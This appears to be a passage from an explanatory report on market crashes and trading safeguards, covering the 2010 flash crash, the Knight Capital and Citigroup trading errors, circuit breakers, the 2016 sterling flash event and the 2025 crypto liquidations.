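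Not every recent run was fast. Credit Suisse lost more money in its run of October 2022 than any other bank in the survey, but it did so over about 40 business days, even though its customers also had banking apps. The Financial Stability Board found little hard information on how much technology contributed, and many of the authorities it asked had no concrete evidence. Twitter posts about Silicon Valley Bank surged on the day of its run, but large depositors also had information from share prices and their own contacts. The Board expects that AI that reads the news and moves corporate deposits could make future runs faster.

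Its advice is mostly about preparation, such as arranging access to central bank loans before a run starts. It also concludes that in a few cases no amount of liquid assets would have saved the bank, so supervisors have to deal with the losses and the concentrated deposits beforehand. After Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, US authorities used the weekend to arrange full protection for its depositors and Signature's, and announced it on Sunday evening. As in 1933, the closure gave officials time to offer a guarantee, but too late to save the bank.

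### The shrinking overnight gap

Since 1987, regulators and exchanges have shortened several of the intervals that gave people time to act. In 1987, US share trades took five business days to settle. The SEC cut this to three in 1995, two in 2017 and one in 2024, and the EU plans to move from two days to one in October 2027.

Faster settlement would have reduced one of the dangers of 1987. If a broker's customers buy a net $100 million of shares a day, five-day settlement leaves $500 million of purchases unpaid at any time. If prices then fall 20 per cent and the customers cannot pay, the broker could lose up to $100 million. With one-day settlement, it could lose up to $20 million. Faster settlement also narrows the mismatch between futures, where losses fell due by the next morning, and shares, where sellers waited a week for their money. But it leaves less time to catch errors and gives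 foreign buyers less time to obtain dollars.

The overnight break in share trading is also getting shorter. US shares already trade overnight on some private venues, and S&P 500 futures trade for most of the day and night on weekdays. In November 2024, the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, to trade shares for up to 23 hours each weekday. Nasdaq, one of the two largest US exchange operators, announced in March 2025 that it planned to offer 24-hour weekday trading from the second half of 2026.

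Investors in Asia gain from this because they can respond to news during their own working day, and a price that moves gradually overnight may jump less at the opening. But overnight markets have fewer traders, so a large sale moves the price further. The Federal Reserve had almost 17 hours between the close on 19 October 1987 and its announcement. If the market had paused for only one hour a day, selling programs could have run for most of that time. Markets would still close at weekends, and trading could still be halted, but a halt at three in the morning is useful only if banks, clearing houses and the central bank have people on duty who can act during it.

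## The official reconstruction of the crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Futures trading paused for only five seconds at the bottom of the fall, whereas officials had a night to respond after the crash of October 1987. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, took 21 weeks to reconstruct the events. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes two collapses of liquidity, the first in S&P 500 futures and the second in individual shares.

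### A program that followed volume

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts, and by 2.30 in the afternoon, New York time, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 per cent. The collapse began in E-minis, electronic futures contracts on the S&P 500 then worth about $55,000 each. Buy orders in the E-mini order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2.30.

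At 2.32, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to a New York Times summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The sale was larger than all the buy orders in the order book, so it depended on new buyers arriving.

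The company used a program from Barclays, a British bank, and chose the settings itself. The program targeted a selling rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's market volume, regardless of price or time.

A volume target usually keeps a large sale from overwhelming a market, because the program slows down when few people are trading. Within the previous year, the same company had made another sale of at least this size, partly by hand and partly with programs that used price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole sale on 6 May.

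The target worked badly because volume also rises when intermediaries trade with one another. Suppose the program sells a contract to a high-frequency firm, which sells it to a second firm, which sells it to a third. The exchange records three trades, but no long-term investor has bought anything yet. The program counts all three trades and sells more.

A simple model shows how far this can go. If V is the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, then

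next minute's sales = 0.09 × (V + m × this minute's sales)

If V is 10,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales settle at about 990 a minute when m is 1, 1,640 when m is 5 and 9,000 when m is 10. If m is above about 11, sales grow every minute until the order is complete. These numbers are illustrative, and much of the trading that afternoon had other causes. But they show how a rule that looks cautious can create a feedback loop that increases the program's own sales when other programs pass contracts around quickly, and a price limit would have broken that loop.

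### The fall in futures

High-frequency traders probably bought the program's first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell, competing with the program for buyers.

| Time (pm, New York) | Event in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2.32 | The program starts selling |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | The price falls about 3 per cent; high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings |
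| 2.45.13 to 2.45.27 | The price falls another 1.7 per cent; high-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts |
| 2.45.28 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2.45.33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| About 2.51 | The program completes its sale while prices are rising |
| 3.08 | The price is almost back to its level before the drop |

Arbitragers also bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 and trades like a single share. As in 1987, this spread the selling from Chicago to New York. SPY fell by over 6 per cent in the four and a half minutes before the pause.

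The arbitragers and long-term investors did not buy enough, and high-frequency traders began to buy and resell contracts among themselves, which the staff call a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds, these traders handled 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Volume was very high, but few buy orders remained. By 2.45.28, the book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the early-morning level.

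### The exchange's pause

At that moment, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the exchange designed this safeguard to prevent chains of stop orders. A stop order to sell becomes active once the price falls to a level the investor has chosen. In a thin market, one such sale can push the price down to the level of the next stop order, and so on.

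The exchange's system checks for this before the trades take place. If the trades would move the price beyond a set range (six index points for the E-mini, or a little over half a per cent), the system stops all trading in the contract. The pause lasts 5 to 20 seconds depending on the contract, and was 5 seconds for the E-mini. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopens with an auction, like the one at the start of each day, in which orders trade at a single price.

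According to the staff, selling pressure eased somewhat during the five-second pause and buying interest increased. The E-mini began to recover shortly after trading resumed, and SPY followed.

### The collapse in individual shares

No market-wide halt stopped share trading on 6 May. The halts that exchanges introduced after 1987 required the Dow to fall by at least 10 per cent, and its deepest loss that day was about 9 per cent.

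Many trading firms had built pauses into their own systems. When prices moved past a preset limit, the software stopped trading and a person had to decide whether to continue. At about 2.45, this happened at many firms at once. Participants told CFTC and SEC staff that they then had to check whether the prices were real or a data error, how much they had already lost, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about.

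These are sensible questions for a single firm, and they let people use their judgement. But while market makers considered them, their buy orders were missing from the market. Some market makers returned with wider spreads or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only some of their usual shares.

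Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop orders from small investors. Brokers normally send many small investors' orders to firms that fill them directly, but most of these firms now passed the orders on to the exchanges. This added to the selling on the exchanges just as buyers were leaving.

The New York Stock Exchange had a safeguard for individual shares. When a share's price moved too quickly, the exchange switched it from automatic trading to a slower mode in which people helped find a price. These switches became unusually frequent from about one o'clock. But the same shares also traded on other exchanges, which did not slow down, and US rules allowed brokers to bypass an exchange in slow mode. Orders could therefore go to venues with even fewer buyers. Ananth Madhavan, whose research Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that the exchange-traded funds with the most extreme prices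 were ones whose trading was spread over many venues, which suggests that this scattering of orders mattered.

The extreme prices came from stub quotes. Market makers had to offer both to buy and to sell at all times, and those who did not want to trade met this duty with prices they never expected anyone to accept. When every serious buy order had gone, a market order to sell traded against an offer to buy at one cent. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40 a few minutes earlier, briefly sold at that price. Some market orders to buy traded at $100,000 a share.

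Extreme prices were rare. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., about two billion shares changed hands, over 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2.40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, were at least 60 per cent away from that price. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, agreed to cancel all of these trades. Trades below the 60 per cent threshold stood, so a small investor who had sold at 55 per cent below the 2.40 price got no relief.

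The prospect of cancellation may also have kept buyers away. A trader who buys 1,000 shares worth $40 for $12 each and quickly resells them at $36 expects a profit of $24,000. If the exchange cancels her purchase but not her sale, she has sold shares she does not own and must buy them back at $40, losing $4,000. Firms told the staff that this risk was one reason they hesitated. A fixed rule for cancellations, known in advance, would have let buyers work out which trades would stand.

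### What the high-frequency traders did

The fullest evidence on who bought and sold in the futures market comes from Kirilenko and colleagues. They had the exchange's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, including the accounts on both sides. They sorted over 15,000 accounts into categories by how much each traded and held. They classified an account as an intermediary if it had traded regularly on the three days before the crash while keeping its net holding very small, regardless of what it did on 6 May.

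| Category | Definition | Behaviour in the crash |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active intermediaries | Never held more than about 4,000 contracts net; sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause |
| Market makers | The other intermediaries, about 190 accounts | Never held more than 1,500 net; kept what they had bought until after the pause |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Accounts whose net position at the end of the day was at least 15 per cent of their own volume | Sellers sold about 30,000 more than buyers bought |
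| Opportunistic traders | Accounts that fit no other category, probably including many arbitragers | Bought most of the difference |
| Small traders | Accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts a day | Under 1 per cent of volume |

The table helps explain why the intermediaries could not stop the fall. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the mutual fund company alone wanted to sell 75,000. High-frequency traders accounted for about a third of the volume on ordinary days, so they seemed to supply a lot of liquidity, but they resold almost everything they bought.

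Kirilenko and colleagues also compared the traders' holdings with the price second by second. On the three days before the crash, market makers tended to buy while the price was falling, which slows a fall. High-frequency traders tended to sell in the same seconds as the price fell, and reversed this within about ten seconds. They often took the last buy orders at a price just before it dropped. They made about 34 per cent of all sales against waiting buy orders, but 55 per cent of the last hundred before a drop. This fits the races for outdated orders described earlier.

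The market makers' trading pattern changed during the crash, while that of the high-frequency traders did not change significantly. The high-frequency traders did not take on more risk to absorb the selling, and the E-mini market did not oblige them to.

Whether this counts as causing the crash depends on what "cause" means, and the researchers' own wording changed over time. In the 2011 version, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. In 2014, they wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by demanding to trade ahead of others. The article published in 2017 describes only how these traders behaved. That caution is appropriate given the method, because prices and holdings affect each other, and a test that finds no change over 13 minutes cannot prove that there was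 none.

The CFTC and SEC staff also drew partly on an early version of the article's research for their description of the futures market, so the agreement between the article and the official account is not independent confirmation.

### Disputes about the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the staff's explanation did not convince everyone in the industry. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give the 75,000-contract sale.

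By the staff's figures, the program contributed substantially to the crash. Before the pause, long-term sellers sold just over 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000 sold by the program, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program, the other sellers would have sold about 45,000, which the buyers could have absorbed if everyone else had behaved in the same way.

But the sale was less than 2 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and the same company had sold as much before without causing a crash. The program also sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in the six minutes or so after the pause, while the price was rising. Its average pace rose from about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause to about 7,000 afterwards. The sale therefore cannot explain the fall by itself. It probably did so much damage because the order book was thin and intermediaries were trying to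 sell at the same time.

Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, studied the program's own trades and found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately. They also argued that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. If arbitragers could no longer rely on selling in one market what they bought in the other, the E-mini would have lost its largest group of buyers.

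David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, looked for trouble earlier in the day. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and a persistent excess of sales or purchases may be a sign of such people. The three economists call this order-flow toxicity. To measure it, they divide trading into buckets of equal volume and estimate how much of each bucket consists of purchases and how much of sales:

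toxicity = average of |purchases - sales| / bucket size

For example, a bucket of 1,000 contracts with 700 sales and 300 purchases has a value of 0.4. On 6 May, the average across buckets was abnormally high for hours before the crash. On this account, market makers were already losing money and had good reason to leave, so the large sale hit a market that was already about to fail. If that is right, regulators could use the measure as an early warning.

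Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko (2014) disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They found that the measure, known technically as VPIN, peaked after the crash, not before it, and predicted little once they allowed for trading volume. Supervisors on 6 May could already see that trading was heavy, so a measure that rises mainly for that reason would have given them little new information. The fall in buy orders from $6 billion to $2.65 billion is simpler evidence that the market was fragile by 2.30.

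In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London and had used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. On 6 May, his program kept up to about $200 million of E-mini sell orders near the current price and changed them some 19,000 times without selling. CFTC officials held him partly responsible for the order imbalance that preceded the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

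Navinder Sarao was guilty of spoofing, but that does not establish that he caused the crash. According to the prosecutors, he switched his program off at about 2.40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. He had also spoofed on many other days when no crash followed. His false sell orders may well have made other traders more reluctant to buy that afternoon, but they totalled $200 million, which was small next to a real sale of $4.1 billion. The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used cannot settle whether he caused the crash, because they omit orders that never traded.

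### What five seconds could do

Nobody could have reviewed the last part of the fall in time to stop it. The price was dropping by more than half a per cent every five seconds, and traders could have used up the remaining buy orders in about a second if no new ones had arrived. A supervisor able to halt trading would first have had to decide whether the cause was an error, a panic or real news, and people facing the same decision at firms that trade shares took minutes. The futures exchange could act at once because its staff had set the six-point range and the length of the pause beforehand.

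Five seconds is too short for people to reassess a market, but long enough for market makers' programs to post new prices, for arbitragers' programs to compare futures with shares, and for a trader who is already watching to place an order. If the pause helped, it was mainly because buy orders could accumulate without sales using them up. The auction may have mattered as much as the wait, because it matched many orders at one price instead of letting each sale push down the price of the next.

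The pauses at individual share-trading firms lasted longer than the pause on the futures exchange but seem to have made matters worse. A firm that paused removed its own buy orders and left everyone else's sell orders in place. The futures exchange stopped buying and selling at the same moment. Shares and futures differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a pause should cover everyone who trades the same thing. The price bands that US regulators later introduced for individual shares do this.

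Whether the pause caused the recovery is less certain. The price began to recover within seconds of the pause, while the program was still selling, so the recovery did not come from the largest seller running out of contracts. But the exchange pauses trading only after an extreme move, and an extremely low price attracts buyers even without a pause. The E-mini had already fallen more than 5 per cent in less than five minutes. Without the pause, the fall might have ended at about the same point, or it might have continued until the E-mini, like Accenture's shares, had no serious buyers left.

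## Case reports: safeguards that failed from 2012 to 2025

Six months after the crash of May 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that keep erroneous orders out of the market. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. Its staff could see that something was wrong but did not stop the trading program in time.

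### People who did not stop the system

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares she wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

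In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a service that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start for small investors. It was supposed to replace Power Peg and used the same switch. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August, the switch therefore activated the new service on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Seven years earlier, Knight had unknowingly disconnected the counter that served as Power Peg's corrective feedback loop, so Power Peg kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

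In response to 212 small customer orders, Knight's SMARS program made over four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the program ran. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

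Knight's staff could have discovered the problem before the market opened at 9.30. From 8.01 that morning, one of the firm's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails, each mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not review them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen did not display position limits or raise an alarm when a position exceeded its limit, and its figures ran late when volume was high.

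The engineers then suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. SMARS stayed connected to the market while they searched for the cause. Disconnecting it would have interrupted customer orders, which is a good reason for a firm to decide in advance when to disconnect, but Knight had no procedure for this.

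On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of an index. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. A person had to confirm the order before it went out. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined the bank's London trading company. Each describes the events in a *Final Notice* (2024).

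The trader checked the total in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by their price. A data feed was down that morning, so the software used a default price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which, apart from the minus sign, was the number the trader expected.

At 8.56, a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader may override, but 65 were hard blocks, which nobody at the desk can override. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without reading the whole list. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The experiments on automation bias give reason to expect this kind of mistake, and the window's design made it easier to make.

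| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading program | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold less than 1 per cent of what reached the trading program, partly because the program spread each order over the rest of the day. The trader had chosen this schedule to get a good average price, and it happened to serve as a time buffer. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

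Three teams could have used that buffer. The first team, which normally watched the bank's own orders, was on leave and had handed over its duties at 8.48, eight minutes before the mistake. The team covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. When prices fell, it telephoned other desks and read the news to find out why, but did not suspect that Citigroup was the cause. The third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

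The trader noticed at 9.07, when a risk report showed that the desk had sold far more than it should have. Finding and cancelling the order took several attempts and lasted until 9.10. The error took about eleven minutes to notice and another three and a half to stop, so an alarm that somebody recognised would have saved much more time than a better cancel button.

### Limits, alarms and kill switches

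Both firms had limits on some orders, but not on the total that mattered. Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion on the order for each stock in its basket. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each but totalled $196 billion. The bank's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire sale. Citigroup introduced it there eleven days after the incident.

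Citigroup also cut the limit on orders for a single stock to $250 million. That alone would not have been enough, because 349 orders just below the new limit could still add up to $87 billion. A $4 billion basket limit would still let through a mistake almost 70 times the size of the intended trade. A lower limit catches more mistakes but also blocks more genuine trades, and staff who keep hitting a limit may press for a higher one.

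Citigroup had already loosened another control in this way. Its trading program suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed it in the next two years. With the threshold at 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight orders on 2 May 2022.

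Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to have controls that block orders whose total would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also catch orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but the limit was not connected to SMARS, the program that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a connected limit would have stopped SMARS almost immediately. Even a firm-wide cap of $100 million would have stopped it after about 40 seconds. The engineers took 45 minutes because they first tried to understand the fault, whereas a cap would have worked without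 a diagnosis.

Knight began its first assessment of its controls before the rule took effect in July 2011. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to set real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not take the opportunity to review its controls more widely.

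Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule and faulted the firm for, among other things, giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

EU law is more explicit about disconnecting. RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018, requires a trading firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue where it trades. It also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages, as well as alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after Brexit.

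The Citigroup case suggests that fast alerts and a means of cancelling are not enough. The 284 alerts appeared within about six seconds, as the orders entered the program, but staff did not act on them. RTS 6 requires staff to monitor trading as it happens, but it is much harder to verify that they are paying attention than to verify how quickly an alert appears. A limit that cancels a whole basket does not require anyone to notice an alert.

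The UK regulators fined Citigroup £27.8 million and £33.9 million. The second fine was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority. The authority had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, an exchange rejected both halves of a matched purchase and sale as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but saw the rejected sale only after the market had closed, which cost the bank $2.7 million. Their monitoring software listed alerts in sequence rather than by size. The overseers' slowest feedback loop, from one accident to a general repair, thus took years at both firms.

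### Halts that removed prices or buyers

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, known as limit up-limit down. Each band is centred on the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40 and the band is 5 per cent, nobody may trade below $38 or above $42. If trading cannot take place inside the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes. The shared pause corrected a weakness of 2010, when one exchange slowed trading while others continued.

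On 24 August 2015, the price bands worked as designed, but the trading pauses may have made some prices recover later. Much of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade all day like a company's. Arbitragers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the holdings are worth $100 and the fund trades at $95, a trader buys the fund and sells the holdings. She can do this safely only if she knows what the holdings are worth and can trade them.

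That morning, many of the holdings had no current price. The New York Stock Exchange used people to help set opening prices on volatile days. According to an SEC staff research note, which Hedge Fund Alpha reprinted in part as *Equity Market Volatility*, the exchange had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 shares by 9.35, five minutes after the official opening, and 86 per cent by 9.45. In the meantime, the unopened shares traded away from the exchange that normally sets their opening price.

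Buy and sell orders near the current price were also scarce. In the opening minutes, their quantity was more than 70 per cent below normal for the largest companies and more than 90 per cent below normal for exchange-traded funds and similar products. Trading volume was several times higher than usual. *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, an article in Financial Advisor, adds that market orders contributed to the excess selling.

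The bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three each. The other 80 per cent of these products had none.

A band that slows a fall can also slow the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $100, but panic selling has brought its average price down to $70. With a 10 per cent band, nobody may pay more than $77, so buyers who want to correct the price have to wait for a pause and an auction. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60 per cent of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. The auctions did not always bring buyers back. A broker's chief executive says that market makers often stayed out of them, according to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a summary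 by SIFMA, the US securities industry's association.

Late openings and trading pauses do not fully explain the fall. QQQ, a large fund that tracks an index of Nasdaq-listed shares, was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. Part of the fall must have come from a shortage of buyers and from sellers who accepted any price.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading in 2015 because it relied on an index that included old prices. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 would have triggered a 15-minute halt. The official index counted each New York share that had not started trading at its Friday close, so its largest fall was 5.2 per cent. An index recalculated from actual trades fell by about 8 per cent. Old prices had also misled arbitragers in 1987. It is uncertain whether a general halt would have helped, but it would have given New York time to open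 its shares before the funds resumed trading.

### Sterling's missing reference price

During the night of 7 October 2016, sterling fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar in less than 40 seconds. Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, put the fall at nearly 10 per cent and note that most of it had reversed ten minutes later. Banks and other dealers trade currencies on many separate platforms, and no authority can halt them all. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange could halt only the sterling futures traded there. The times below come from *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), which the Bank for International Settlements prepared with help from its member central banks.

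| UK time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00.07.03 to 00.07.11 | Heavy selling lowers sterling from $1.2600 to $1.2494 |
| 00.07.15 | The futures exchange pauses trading for 10 seconds; currency dealers' spreads widen sharply |
| 00.07.29 | Futures reach their daily limit of $1.2217 and cannot trade lower |
| 00.07.34 | Sterling reaches $1.20 on the main dealing platform, and several platforms run out of buy orders |
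| 00.07.41 | Sterling trades at $1.1491 |
| 00.09.29 | The futures exchange stops trading for two minutes |
| 00.11.57 | It pauses trading for another 10 seconds |
| About 00.20 | Sterling settles about 2.2 per cent below its starting level |

Between the first pause and the reopening at 00.11.29, sterling futures could trade freely for only about four seconds. Some market makers relied on futures both to set their prices in the currency market and to hedge their risk. At 00.07.41, the lowest permitted futures price was about 6 per cent above sterling's price in the currency market. Programs designed to stop when their price sources diverge or stop updating could therefore be expected to stop at that moment.

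Like the share-trading firms in 2010, many dealers needed a person's permission to resume trading after their own halts, which lasted from two to 30 minutes. It was after midnight in London, and some of the staff on duty elsewhere had little experience of trading sterling and were allowed to take only small risks. The FCA concluded in *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* that the departure of investment banks and other dealers amplified the fall.

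The same exchange's pause in May 2010 may have helped end the fall in S&P 500 futures, but it covered the market where the collapse had begun. Sterling futures usually account for only 5 to 10 per cent of sterling trading, so halting them left most of the market open but without one of its guides to the price.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is cautious about how much the halts contributed. Spreads in the currency market had started to widen about a second before the first pause, and the steep fall just beforehand was also a reason for dealers to withdraw. Banks that had sold currency options may also have needed to sell sterling as it fell, to limit their risk. These sales and customers' stop orders could have added up to £3.5 billion, compared with just over £2 billion that changed hands on the two main venues in those ten minutes. The BIS found no single cause and could not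 rule out a typing error or market abuse.

### Selling before the market closes

A halt that covers everyone can also cause trouble if traders see it coming. From January 2016, China's stock exchanges had a circuit breaker based on an index of 300 large companies. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index moved by 5 per cent and ended for the day if it moved by 7 per cent.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5 per cent shortly after one in the afternoon. When trading resumed, it fell a further 2 percentage points in about six minutes. On Thursday 7 January, it had fallen 5 per cent by about 9.42 in the morning. Trading resumed at about 9.57, and the exchanges closed for the day about two minutes later. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

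After the first halt, investors who wanted to sell that day knew that another fall of 2 per cent would close the market. This gave them a reason to sell at once, and each sale brought the closure nearer. The second limit therefore undermined the halt, which was meant to give investors time to think. US rules leave more room, with 15-minute halts at falls of 7 and 13 per cent and a closure for the day only at 20 per cent. Depositors had a similar reason to rush to withdraw their money before Roosevelt's bank holiday, but they had to guess when the banks would close, while Chinese investors knew what fall would trigger a closure.

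The selling had other causes. Investors were worried about weak economic data and a falling currency, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with no circuit breaker in force, Chinese shares fell again, by about 5 per cent. The sequence of events on 4 and 7 January is consistent with investors rushing to sell before trading closed, but two days are too few to show how much of the fall this rush caused.

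### Automatic sales without a common pause

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade day and night, and no market-wide circuit breaker covers them. On Friday 10 October 2025, after US stock exchanges had closed for the weekend, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 10 per cent, and many smaller cryptocurrencies fell much further.

Much of the selling was automatic. A crypto trader who deposits $10,000 can often bet on $100,000 of a currency. A 10 per cent fall in its price would wipe out her deposit, so the exchange's software sells her position shortly before that. This forced sale, or liquidation, pushes the price down further and may trigger the next trader's liquidation. Portfolio insurance created a similar but slower loop in 1987, when clearing houses asked for more money and waited for it. A crypto exchange's software sells within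 moments.

The size of the liquidations is disputed. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion in 24 hours and warned that the true total was probably higher because Binance, the largest exchange, published only part of its liquidations. The figure is the total size of the positions, which is much larger than the traders' losses. If every position had been ten times its deposit, the $19 billion in liquidations would have wiped out about $1.9 billion of deposits.

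Some exchanges also forcibly closed profitable positions when losing traders' deposits and the exchange's reserves were not enough to pay the winning ones. This protects the exchange but can expose a careful customer to losses. If she owns $100,000 of a currency and has bet the same amount on a fall, she is protected whether the price rises or falls, until the exchange closes her bet.

Prices on a single exchange could also trigger sales that prices elsewhere did not justify. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar on other exchanges. Binance valued some customers' USDe collateral at its own market price, so the collateral appeared to have lost a third of its value. Binance later compensated affected customers.

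A halt on one exchange would not have solved these problems, because that exchange's customers would have been unable to sell or hedge while prices kept falling elsewhere, as happened to some extent with sterling. A common halt would require exchanges in many countries to follow the same rule. If it also suspended liquidations, the exchanges would be exposed to further losses.

### A swing without a clear cause

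The market for US government bonds had a similar swing on 15 October 2014, but no safeguard obviously failed. The market was worth $12.7 trillion (Liberty Street Economics, *Just Released*, 2015) and was among the easiest in the world for trading large sums. Between 9.33 and 9.45 that morning, the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, and this fall corresponds to a price rise of roughly 1.4 per cent. Staff of five US authorities investigated the swing in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015).

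Yields had already fallen after weak retail sales figures at 8.30, but there was no important news at 9.33. The staff also found no large order like the one of 6 May 2010. The net positions of the main groups of traders changed little during those twelve minutes, so a general rush into bonds does not explain the swing either.

The order book had become much thinner in the previous hour. Banks widened their spreads and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale. Specialised trading firms, many of them high-frequency traders, kept their spreads narrow but reduced the quantities they offered. A trader who looked only at the spread would have thought the market was in better condition than it was.

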